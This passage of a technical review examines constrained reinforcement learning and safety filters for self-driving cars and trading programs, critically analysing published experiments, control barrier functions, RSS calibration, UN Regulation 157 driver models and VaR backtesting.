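Yan and colleagues warn that penalties and average-cost limits can permit violations early in training and when conditions change afterwards. If the fast style crashes on 15% of real trips instead of 10%, the policy that drives fast on one trip in five has a cost of 0.03, which is 50% over the budget. The multiplier would rise in response only if training continued on real trips.

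The guarantee also holds only for the policy exactly as trained, including its randomness. With a budget of 0.06, the best policy in the two-style example drives fast on 60% of trips. If engineers remove the randomness before release, so that the car always picks the more likely style, it will drive fast on every trip and exceed the budget.

### Two driving experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their temporal-logic method in the CARLA simulator, with three runs per method that differed only in their random starting point:

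| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian constraint | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| Temporal logic, budget of 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| Temporal logic, budget of 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |

The temporal-logic versions look safer, but with only three runs each, the differences between versions are about as large as the variation between runs. The version with the stricter cost limit had an average cost of 0.25, more than 12 times that limit. It also recorded 154 collisions, compared with 8 for unconstrained PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the lower collision rate reported for it. A version with a loose limit on collisions and no temporal rules completed 26.9% of the route, though with very large variation. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the temporal logic made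 the driving safer, and even the best policies completed only about a quarter of the route.

Tetteh and Fleming used the MetaDrive simulator to test whether CLIP, a vision-language model, could improve PPO with a Lagrangian constraint. CLIP scored images of the road against text descriptions of good and bad driving. A high score for good driving added a bonus to the reward, and the score for bad driving entered the update of the Lagrange multiplier. A trip counted as a violation if its cost exceeded the budget of 25, and as a catastrophe if it exceeded 100.

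| Setting | Catastrophes without and with CLIP | Violations without and with CLIP | Average reward without and with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0%; 32.7% | 18.0%; 38.7% | −307; −845 |
| Medium | 26.0%; 28.0% | 32.8%; 36.0% | −794; −543 |
| Hard | 31.6%; 19.4% | 39.2%; 26.0% | −653; −468 |

In the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, catastrophes fell by 12.2 percentage points with CLIP (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). In the easy setting they rose by 18.7 points, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Part of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of hard-setting trips with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Two sets of hard-setting runs with the same configuration also differed by 8.2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

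In a separate race-car simulator, CLIP scores gave no warning of collisions. The score for dangerous driving was, if anything, lower in the 40 steps before contact than at other times. The researchers did not measure warning times in MetaDrive. The multiplier could not have used a warning anyway, because it receives only one average per 20,000-step round, which erases the order of events. The CLIP term barely changed the multiplier, so the reward bonus is the more likely source of the differences.

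In the hard setting, 31.6% of the Lagrangian baseline's trips had a cost above 100, so its average cost was above 31.6 even if every other trip had zero cost. The policy therefore exceeded the average budget of 25 it was trained to keep, even though the test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios. The tests switched off the policy's randomness, which may account for some of the excess.

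### Two trading experiments

Recent trading experiments often treat risk as an objective or a penalty. Wu and colleagues trained their CVaR policy on daily Bitcoin data from 2018 onwards and tested it on the last 918 days, up to June 2026. Each day the policy chose one of six positions, from 100% short to 100% long. The main baseline used the same CVaR objective with fixed training settings, while the new method adapted them:

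| Policy | Return | Maximum drawdown | Average loss on the worst 40% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, adaptive training | 23.61% | 6.46% | 0.41% |
| CVaR, fixed training | 19.22% | 17.77% | 0.50% |
| Always 20% in Bitcoin | 11.25% | 12.61% | 0.42% |
| Buy and hold | 35.43% | 52.21% | 2.10% |

The adaptive policy's volatility was 9.57%, almost the same as always holding 20% in Bitcoin. This suggests that it nearly always chose 20% long or 20% short, the smallest positions available. A simple position limit would have reduced daily losses just as much. The policy added a better choice of direction, which raised the return and roughly halved the drawdown. The researchers repeated the training 20 times, but every test used the same price history, so the small variation between runs reflects only the randomness of training.

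*PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) penalised increases in drawdown. Its policy traded SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, after training on data from 2010 to 2017. In the test period, 2020 to 2022, it returned 27.62% with a maximum drawdown of 18.47%, compared with a drawdown of 34.10% for buying and holding. A PPO baseline with a constant drawdown penalty had a drawdown of 9.51% but returned 5.91%. Over five training runs, an algorithm rewarded only for profit had a smaller average drawdown than PPO-HRAP but a lower return.

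The learned response to the penalty probably explains little of the reduction. In normal conditions, a 1% fall from the portfolio's peak lowers the reward by 0.01 through the loss itself and by only 0.0005 through the penalty. Even at the highest level of market stress, the penalty adds 12.5% to the loss. A fixed rule has far more influence because it determines 60% of every position, while the neural network determines 40%. When prices are falling and volatility is extreme, the rule's target is 80% short, so the combined position is between 8% and 88% short whatever the network outputs.

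Neither trading experiment set a maximum loss, so neither has a violation rate. Duong and Huynh's policy would have broken a 15% drawdown limit in the test period, but it was not trained with such a limit.

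## What does a filter that checks every action add?

Training methods such as the Lagrangian method limit what a policy does on average. A safety filter checks each action just before it takes effect, so it can stop a single dangerous lane change or trade even when the policy meets its average limit. The filter works regardless of how the policy chooses actions, but its guarantee depends on its own model of what could happen next and fails if that model is wrong.

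### From a proposed action to a safe one

At every step, the filter predicts the possible consequences of the action the policy proposes. If any of them is unsafe, it substitutes another action. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when anything above 0.5 m/s² is unsafe. A projection filter would choose the nearest safe action, 0.5 m/s², while a replacement filter would discard the proposal and apply a fallback, such as braking.

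Krasowski also describes masking, in which the filter first works out the safe actions and the policy chooses only among them. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found masking only in systems that choose from a list of separate actions, such as "change lane" and "go straight".

A filter has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, so *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of this set. For a real car or portfolio, the set is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so practical filters use a smaller one, which also rules out some safe actions.

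### A shield from a formal model

Some writers call any safety filter a shield, but Oh and colleagues reserve the word for a filter computed from a simplified model with a finite number of states.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall along a road divided into five-metre cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves forward at the new speed. The computer first marks every crash as unsafe. It then marks every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The resulting table gives the number of free cells the car needs in front of it, which is three at speed 3, one at speed 2, and none at speed 1 or 0.

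A car at speed 2 with five free cells ahead may keep its speed, because it will then have three cells left and need only one to stop. The shield blocks it from accelerating to speed 3, because it would then have two cells left and need three to stop. Even with the hardest braking, it would crash two steps later.

The heavy computation happens before the drive, and the car only has to look up the answer in a table. But the table grows quickly with each quantity added to the model. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states. The model also has to round in the safe direction, so a car 14 metres from the wall has two free cells, not three.

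If other road users move at random, a shield may have to allow some risk. Krasowski describes an earlier method that blocks an action when its calculated risk exceeds a threshold. In small grid worlds, this method gave higher rewards from the start of training.

### Keeping a safe stop available

A reachable-set check avoids the huge table by examining only the present situation. In a 2020 study from the thesis, Krasowski and two co-authors at the Technical University of Munich trained a policy to choose between going straight and changing lane on a motorway. For each option, a planner calculates a path up to 2.7 seconds long and adds an emergency stop at the end. The filter permits the option only if the path avoids the surrounding vehicles' reachable sets and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

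The car normally doesn't make the emergency stop, because it has a new approved plan before the stop begins. If no option passes the check, a cruise control system that keeps a proven safe distance takes over.

### A control barrier function for drawdown

A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. It is zero at the limit and positive inside it. The filter requires:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

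The number α, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. If the margin is positive now and every step meets the condition, it never becomes negative. To find the nearest safe action, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise over u:  (u − u_policy)²

subject to:  the condition on h, in the worst assumed case

u_policy is the policy's proposal and u is the action the filter lets through. When the limits are linear, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

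Take a portfolio with a peak value of 100, a present value of 92 and a drawdown limit of 10%, so its value must not fall below 90. The margin is 2. Suppose the worst assumed return in one step is −3%, cash earns nothing, and α is 1, so that a single step may use the whole margin. If x is the amount in shares, the filter requires:

92 − 0.03x ≥ 90

Exposure can therefore be at most about 67. If the policy proposes 80, the filter cuts the position to 67 and keeps the rest in cash.

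Suppose the share price opens 8% lower the next morning. The portfolio loses 5.3 and falls to about 86.7, 13.3% below its peak. The filter solved its problem correctly, but the portfolio breaks the limit because the price fell further than the assumed worst case. The program could not have sold on the way down because no trades took place between the two prices.

A more pessimistic assumption would have protected the portfolio, at the cost of investing less of it:

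| Worst assumed return | Largest exposure | Value after an 8% fall |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | 67 | 86.7 |
| −5% | 40 | 88.8 |
| −8% | 25 | 90.0 |
| −20% | 10 | 91.2 |

Lowering α has a similar effect. With α at 0.1 and a worst assumed return of −3%, the portfolio may lose only 0.2 in the next step, so the program can hold at most 6.7 in shares. Shares would have to fall 30% in one step to break the limit. But the same setting lets the program invest only 33 of its 100 even when the portfolio is at its peak.

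### The matching assumption on the road

A driving filter needs a limit on how hard other vehicles can brake or swerve. Suppose the limit is 1 m/s² for the sideways acceleration of a car in the next lane. That car can move 1.1 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds, so the filter permits a pass that takes 1.5 seconds with a gap of 1.5 metres. If the other driver swerves at 4 m/s², the gap closes in less than 0.9 seconds.

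Tyre grip physically limits what drivers can do. The Munich motorway study assumed a maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s², based on typical values for midsize cars. A share price has no comparable limit, so the worst case in a trading filter is always a judgement about the future. But the Munich filters also assume that other drivers obey certain traffic rules, which people can break much more easily than they can exceed the grip of their tyres.

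### Results on motorways and at junctions

The motorway study used recorded German traffic. The researchers removed one vehicle from each recording and gave the policy the task of reaching that vehicle's final position. They trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier observations and one without:

| Policy | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no filter | 1.3% | 95.0% |
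| Without memory, no filter | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, filtered | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, filtered | 0% | 75.4% |

The filter removed every collision that the car caused, but the car failed to reach its goal more often. The researchers did not count collisions in which recorded vehicles drove into the back of the car, because recorded vehicles cannot react to it.

At junctions, the cost was far higher. For a 2022 study, also in the thesis, Krasowski and two co-authors used recordings from three junctions in Aachen. They assumed that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s². One part of the filter checked distances within lanes and during lane changes. The other let the car enter a junction only if nobody else could reach the same area at the same time. The ranges cover the three junctions:

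| Filter | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4–7.2% | 44–75% |
| Lanes only | 1.9–4.6% | 55–76% |
| Junctions only | 2.4–4.9% | 30–52% |
| Both | 0% | 25–30% |

Using only one half of the filter was not reliably safer than using no filter. At one junction, the collision rate was 2.4% with either half alone, compared with 1.4% without a filter. At the other two junctions, checking lanes did help the car reach its goal.

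The complete filter prevented all collisions that were the car's fault, but the car reached its goal in fewer than a third of the tests. Krasowski attributes this mainly to the junction check, which ignores right of way. Even when other drivers had to yield, the car waited until none of them could reach the junction. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the filtered car mostly stopped there.

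These tests were also easier than real driving, because the program received the exact position and speed of every vehicle and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The zero is good evidence that the filter does what its designers intended under those conditions. A street where a parked van could hide a child would need a different model, probably an even more cautious one.

### Results in hedging and trading

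Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a drawdown filter to a policy that traded 30 stocks in each of four markets. The policy first learned to imitate a mixture of five trading strategies, then continued to learn from its own profits. The filter corrected the policy's trades in both stages, with α set to 0.1.

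The filter sets each stock's worst assumed return at its average daily return over a recent 20-day window minus one standard deviation. If returns followed a normal distribution, a stock would do worse than this on about 16% of days, or 40 trading days a year. The filter applies the worst assumed returns to all stocks at once, which adds some caution for a mixed portfolio. But in a crash, most stocks fall together, and by much more than one standard deviation.

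On US stocks, the researchers also trained a version without the filter. Its maximum drawdown was 25.9%, compared with 18.0% for the filtered version, while total returns were almost the same at 53% and 54%. This is the clearest evidence that the filter helped. The comparison with other strategies is less consistent (the test period ran from January 2024 to September 2025):

| Market | Filtered policy | Ordinary PPO, no filter | Buy and hold |
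|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.0% | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| United Kingdom | 11.4% | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| India | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Taiwan | 28.4% | 26.5% | 33.8% |

The table shows maximum drawdowns. The filtered policy earned much more than the other two in every market, so it may have needed the filter more. But a drawdown of 28.4% seems inconsistent with a hard limit. The loosest limit in the paper's separate tests on US stocks was 20%, and if a similar limit applied in Taiwan, the filter did not enforce it.

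*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to hedging, which is trading to offset the risk of a position one already holds. The position here is in options, whose risk changes constantly. A policy trained to reduce CVaR proposes trades in products linked to the S&P 500 and to the VIX, an index of expected volatility. A quadratic program then finds the nearest trade that satisfies barrier conditions, for example on leverage and drawdown. The trade must also stay within limits on its size, on how much it differs from the previous trade, and on how far the hedge may stray from its target.

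Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits whenever the program had a solution with zero slack. Slack is the amount by which a solution misses a condition, so this is close to true by definition. The accompanying theorem is more informative because it shows that the portfolio also stays safe when the market model is slightly wrong, as long as the filter keeps an extra margin at least as large as the worst effect of the error. For example, if an unexpected price move could reduce the barrier function by up to 0.5, the filter has to leave at least 0.5 to spare, and whoever sets that margin has to know that 0.5 is the worst case.

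The tests used an artificial market. Zhang's graphs show smaller losses in the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes than with the quadratic program alone, but the paper describes the effect of removing each component only as better, worse or mixed. The filter also records which limit forced each correction and how large the correction was, so risk staff could see, for instance, that the leverage cap had cut an order in half.

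Zhang's two hedging papers also show how hard it is to define caution. Shortly before an option expires, *Tail-Safe Hedging* forces the hedge to follow its target more closely by narrowing the permitted distance between them. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025) instead widens the range in which its controller does not trade, because the volatility signals are least reliable then.

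### Waymo's onboard validation layer

Waymo's cars also check a learned driver's output before acting on it. According to Waymo's post on its ten AI lessons, a separate onboard validation layer checks every trajectory proposed by the company's generative model against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as "a hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. In the Munich filters, by contrast, every step follows from stated assumptions. A learned check can take account of things that are hard to write as formulas, such as whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. But it can also be wrong in ways that nobody has predicted, so a "hard" layer may still fail to recognise a bad path.

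It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the model that generates the trajectories. Waymo says that this model also produces signals for validating them. If the model overlooked a cyclist and the layer relied on those signals, the layer could approve a path through the cyclist. Neither post explains how much the layer relies on the signals, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection.

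Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defends the design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Thirumalai says pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that this argument also helps Waymo commercially, because competitors such as Tesla and Wayve are building end-to-end systems.

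### During training or only afterwards

A policy that learns in the real world needs the filter from the first step. In simulation, the filter is optional during training, and the Munich motorway study trained policies with and without it. Filtered policies learned in one million steps instead of three million. But each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.11 because the filter had to check every available action, so training took about 16 times as long.

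For this task, adding the filter after training worked just as well as training with it. When the policies trained without a filter drove with one, they caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of tests, about the same as the better of the two policies trained with the filter.

Policies that had trained with the filter collided in 23% and 27% of tests without it, compared with about 1% for policies that had never had one. The filter-trained policies had not experienced dangerous situations in training, so they had not learned to avoid them. This matches the Tianjin experiment, in which a policy's success rate fell when the researchers switched off its filter.

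A policy trained without its filter may also keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. For example, a car might start to pull out, brake because the filter rejects the move, and try again a moment later. Oh and colleagues call this "chattering". Training with the filter lets the policy learn what happens after each correction. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robots that compete in a game, uses the same filter in training and in play so that the robots learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

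Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit how good a safe policy can become, which is a common worry about filters. Such a filter leaves every safe action available, so the best safe policy remains possible, and a learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment can find the best safe policy in the filtered one. In their simulated robot tasks, filtered policies had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

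The proof requires a filter that blocks only unsafe actions, a safe starting state, and an environment whose rules do not change over time. The junction filter in Munich failed the first condition, since it kept the car waiting when the car had right of way, and markets fail the last. The theorem is still useful because it shows that lost performance comes from the filter's excess caution, not from filtering itself.

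### When no safe action is left

Sometimes a filter finds no action it can approve, though it may have missed one. The game-playing robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* search for a safe action for a fixed number of steps and, if they find none, switch to a fallback policy. That policy is itself learned, so it has no proof of safety.

The Munich junction filter has a stronger fallback, because every plan it approves includes a checked way to stop safely. If the filter can't approve a new plan, the car carries out the rest of the last approved one, either stopping before the junction or accelerating until it is clear of the junction and then stopping. This works as long as the other vehicles stay within the assumed limits. If a driver comes through at 100 kilometres an hour on the wrong side of the road, the old plan may no longer be safe either, and the car can only try to make the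 crash less severe.

In trading, doing nothing can be unsafe. Legally required pre-trade controls can block an order, but a portfolio that holds 90 in shares when the safe maximum is 67 has to sell 23. If another limit allows it to sell only 10 per step, the two limits conflict and the quadratic program has no solution. Zhang then allows some slack in the constraints, at a heavy penalty, and records an incident. If the solver itself fails, the system switches to a simpler controller.

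The drawdown filter has the same difficulty after the 8% fall. The portfolio is worth 86.7, so its margin is −3.3. With α at 0.1, the barrier condition requires the margin to improve to −3.0 in the next step, even in the worst case. Selling every share would leave the margin at −3.3, so even holding only cash doesn't satisfy the condition. The designer has to decide beforehand what the program should do in this case, such as selling everything as fast as it can find buyers or holding the shares until a person decides.

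## How is a constraint checked against what the domain requires?

A filter can enforce a limit at every step and still leave a car or a portfolio in danger, because the limit may be wrong. If it is too loose, harm happens while every check passes. If it is too strict, ordinary behaviour fails the check or the system stops doing its job, like the filtered car at the Aachen junctions. If the limit measures the wrong thing, violations are only weakly related to harm. For example, a cap on the size of each order does not stop a program from losing money in thousands of small orders.

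To find these faults, engineers compare the constraint with evidence from the domain. They usually check a traffic rule against recorded human driving, and they check a risk limit against the losses that followed.

### Running a traffic rule on recorded traffic

Researchers have filmed German traffic with drones and published datasets that give every vehicle's position 25 times a second. The highD dataset covers motorways near Cologne, and inD covers urban junctions. To test a formalised rule on these recordings, a program checks which of the rule's conditions are true in each frame, evaluates the formula for each vehicle, and counts the violations.

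The Munich researchers who wrote the cut-in rule with the three-second exemption ran their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long. The highD results were:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 63% |
| Speed limit | 78% |
| No unnecessary braking | 95% |
| No holding up traffic | 99.8% |
| All rules tested | 37% |

A low figure can mean that drivers break a sound law, that the formula demands more than the law does, or that the recording contains errors. For the speed limit, the first explanation is the obvious one. The safe distance is harder to judge. The required gap between two vehicles at 30 metres per second is 11 metres, which is hardly strict, but behind a lorry at 25 metres per second it rises to 24 metres. A driver who closes in on the lorry just before overtaking may break the rule for a second or two, and counts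 the same in the table as one who tailgates throughout the recording.

Errors in the recordings can also affect the figures. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public recordings and found that just over half of drivers kept strictly to the safe-distance rule. In some of those recordings, vehicles overlap because of perception errors, and a program that measures gaps would count each overlap as a violation.

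The compliance rate also depends on which vehicles are counted. At two junctions in the inD dataset, about 90% of vehicles complied with the Munich group's stop-sign rule, but most vehicles there never face a stop sign and are counted as complying. If a fifth of all vehicles faced one, 90% compliance overall would mean that about half of that fifth broke the rule. Violators typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it.

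A rule may be worth keeping even if drivers often violate it. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal however many people do it, and stopping properly delays a self-driving car by a few seconds. But the formula for this rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, so a driver who stops for two seconds also violates it. A designer who sees a 10% violation rate has to look at individual cases to find out which part of the formula each driver violated.

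Recorded traffic also exposes mistakes in the rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, report that running their rules on a public dataset helped them find errors in how they had defined their conditions. But a recording is a weak test of a rule that nobody in it breaks. No vehicle in the highD sample stopped or reversed, so 100% compliance with the rules against stopping and reversing shows only that the formulas raise no false alarms. The Munich researchers therefore added artificial scenes to test their junction rules, including one in which a car runs a red light. The definitions can also determine whether a tested car passes. *ScenicRules* compared three ways of formalising its rules and found that the choice significantly changed the results.

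### Fitting RSS to human drivers

The RSS following distance depends on the two vehicles' speeds and on four parameters that no statute specifies. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* sets rear braking at 6 m/s² to match a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be about half the speed in kilometres an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, RSS gives 48 metres and the rule gives 50. The match is worse at other speeds, with 21 metres against 25 at 50 kilometres an hour, and 127 against 100 at 200.

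Researchers also fit the parameters to naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's everyday trips. Huang, Elli and colleagues propose one such method in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* summarises another study, which selected dangerous car-following events from recordings in Shanghai and adjusted the parameters with an optimisation algorithm. The adjusted model was safer than both the original and the human drivers. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from past trajectories, partly to make RSS less conservative.

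Fitting RSS parameters to recorded driving can make the safe distance a description of how people already drive, because the recordings show how closely people follow but not how well the car brakes. Suppose drivers at 30 m/s typically follow at 30 metres, one second behind. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s², RSS gives a safe distance of 30 metres only if the rear car can brake at 7 m/s². An algorithm that fits this braking parameter to the recordings will therefore set it to 7 m/s², even for a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road.

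It makes more sense to measure the car's own braking on a test track and use traffic data only for assumptions about other road users. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these assumptions as a balance between safety and usefulness that can vary with local expectations. Ordinary traffic is still a poor guide to the worst case. The highD recordings contain no accidents, so the hardest braking in them is probably gentler than the hardest a car will encounter.

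*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the true values vary with the vehicle and the road, and that a car has only rough estimates of them. It also warns that surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows the RSS rules. For example, a car may be following at the right distance for dry asphalt when it reaches a patch of ice.

### Cut-ins under UN Regulation 157

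UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without constant human supervision. It uses driver models to determine which collisions such a car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in. If the model avoids the collision, the car must avoid it too, but if the model crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable. The model is therefore part of the specification, and a model that drives poorly makes the requirement too loose.

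The simplest model in the regulation is a formula. If the vehicle cutting in is slower and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever:

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the other vehicle enters the lane 11 metres ahead, the formula permits a crash. A human driver who noticed the vehicle drifting across might have slowed earlier and avoided the crash.

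The regulation also describes a simulated "competent and careful" driver, who notices a cut-in when the other vehicle moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver brakes hard 1.15 seconds later, but only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared both models with RSS and with their own Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently at a low risk and harder as the risk grows. None of the four involves reinforcement learning, though a regulator could use any of them to judge a learned policy. The researchers, who work for the European Commission, took the 99 most severe cut-ins from highD. Human drivers had avoided a collision in all of them, so a good model should call every one preventable. To look for excessive caution, they also ran the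 models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes:

| Model | Cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable | Pairs in which it braked without a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

The regulation's two models are too loose. In every case they wrongly excused, the human driver had braked at no more than 3 m/s², much less than in an emergency stop. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked in 6.5% of the pairs without a cut-in, usually gently, while RSS braked rarely but hard. The human drivers slowed at some point in 78% of the pairs, though often for other reasons, such as the traffic ahead.

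An overcautious rule can cause collisions as well as slow a car down. In other simulations, a much slower vehicle close ahead drifted very gradually toward the car's path. A car that kept its speed would have passed before their paths met, but the RSS model braked as a precaution and collided with the other vehicle.

The Fuzzy Safety Model did well in a comparison that its own designers ran, and the UN added it to the regulation as a second reference driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, then tested both reference drivers on 38 near-crashes from American recordings. They removed each human driver's reaction, kept the car at a constant speed, and let the model decide when to brake:

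| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Of the 38 events, 24 would have ended in a crash without any reaction. The competent and careful driver model crashed when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, because the model's reaction time is the same no matter how sudden the cut-in is. The Fuzzy Safety Model once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. If the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes earlier than a careful person would, it may avoid crashes that a careful person could not, which would make the legal requirement too strict.

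The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the 38 events were selected to include only near-crashes. But crashes made up less than 0.5% of the 685 events in the original set, so leaving them out probably changed little. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers than to careful ones, which makes the late braking of the competent and careful driver model look worse.

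A driving system can also pass a cut-in test while being too cautious. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system not based on reinforcement learning, completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision. It was rated "ultra-conservative" in 91% of the runs when measured by time to collision, but in only 19% when measured by gap size. An engineer would have to decide which measure describes the overcaution before trying to correct it.

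### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Careful drivers do many things that aren't written in any statute, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars. Inverse constrained learning is a method for estimating these unwritten limits from behaviour. The algorithm starts with an assumed reward, such as a short journey, and trains a policy to maximise it. If the policy increases its reward by doing something that recorded drivers avoid, the algorithm raises the penalty for that action and trains the policy again, repeating this until the policy behaves like the drivers.

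Suppose the policy passes parked cars at 50 kilometres an hour and the drivers pass them at 30. The algorithm infers that 50 is too fast near parked cars. But if the drivers slowed down for a speed bump that is missing from the data, the algorithm has learned a false rule about parked cars. Several constraints can usually explain the same recordings, so more data from the same street may not be enough to identify the right one.

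Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, use a related method that learns directly from the drivers' movements. It assigns a cost φ to each change from one state to the next, and treats changes with a low cost as more likely:

p(next state | present state) ∝ exp(−φ)

Training lowers φ for the movements in the recordings. After training, a movement counts as a violation if its φ is above 0.05. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each step within this limit and 0 otherwise. A planner combines the learned limit with hand-written ones, including a maximum speed of 13.9 metres per second and a minimum distance of 10 metres to the vehicle in front.

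The researchers learned φ from part of a single inD recording with 384 trajectories, then tested the method without retraining on highD and on rounD, a set of roundabout recordings:

| Constraint | Violations on highD | Violations on rounD |
|---|---|---|
| Learned limit | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Collision | 4.58% | 4.70% |
| Speed | 3.62% | 3.34% |
| Acceleration | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The paper's headline result of 0.00% measures the policy against the same learned function that training rewarded it for satisfying. It is evidence that the policy stays within the limit, but not that the limit matches what drivers avoid. A function that permitted everything would also produce 0.00%. The training objective, as printed, would even favour such a function, because it treats a term that depends on φ as a constant and is therefore highest when φ is zero everywhere. A better test would apply the function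 to dangerous movements and count how many it rejects.

The collision figure of 4.58% is more informative, but it may include close following as well as contact, because the only matching formula in the paper is the 10-metre minimum distance. The written limits also need validation. The only maximum speed listed is 50 kilometres an hour, which suits a town but not the motorways in highD.

### When the demonstrations contain bad habits

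A method that treats recorded behaviour as correct will copy drivers' mistakes. If more than a third of motorway drivers follow too closely, a constraint learned from them will permit it. Habits also differ between places. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from Chinese junctions with traffic lights, reports that 18% of motor vehicles ran a red light at one site in Chongqing and that 42% of cyclists and other non-motorised road users did so in Tianjin. Its detection procedure also flags crossings on yellow, which may account for part of these figures. At another Chongqing site, 53% of vehicles crossed a solid line before the junction. Engineers need such data to predict how other road users will behave, but should not use it to set the car's own rules.

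One remedy is to learn from people and correct the result with written rules. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to copy expert driving from the CARLA simulator, after which it passed 92.9% of checks based on the UK Highway Code (*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*). They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping the rules and a penalty for departing from the expert's action, and the best version passed 97.6%.

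The rules can prevail over the expert's example because their term in the reward is larger. If one rule applies, keeping it instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05, while reducing the throttle from 0.8 to 0.3 against the expert's example lowers it by only 0.25. The gain is smaller when several rules apply, because the reward averages over them, but with three it is still about 0.68.

These pass rates depend on how the researchers translated the Highway Code into numerical rules, because the Code states many duties in general terms. They also depend on a separate vision-language model that supplies facts about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross. If the model misses the pedestrian, the check isn't applied and the car counts as passing. The evaluation covered only single actions on stored scenes, so it does not show how the car would drive over a whole trip.

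### Counting breaches of a VaR limit

A trading firm can use past data to check whether its risk estimates are accurate, but not to find out how much it ought to lose. If a program must keep its one-day VaR below $1 million at 99% confidence, the firm needs a model that estimates VaR each day. To backtest the model, the firm compares each estimate with the next day's result and counts a breach when the loss exceeds the estimate. Over 250 trading days, a correct model produces 2.5 breaches on average.

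The Basel Committee's rules for banks sort the number of breaches into three zones. More breaches raise the multiplier that the bank applies when it calculates its capital. The last two columns assume that breaches on different days are independent:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
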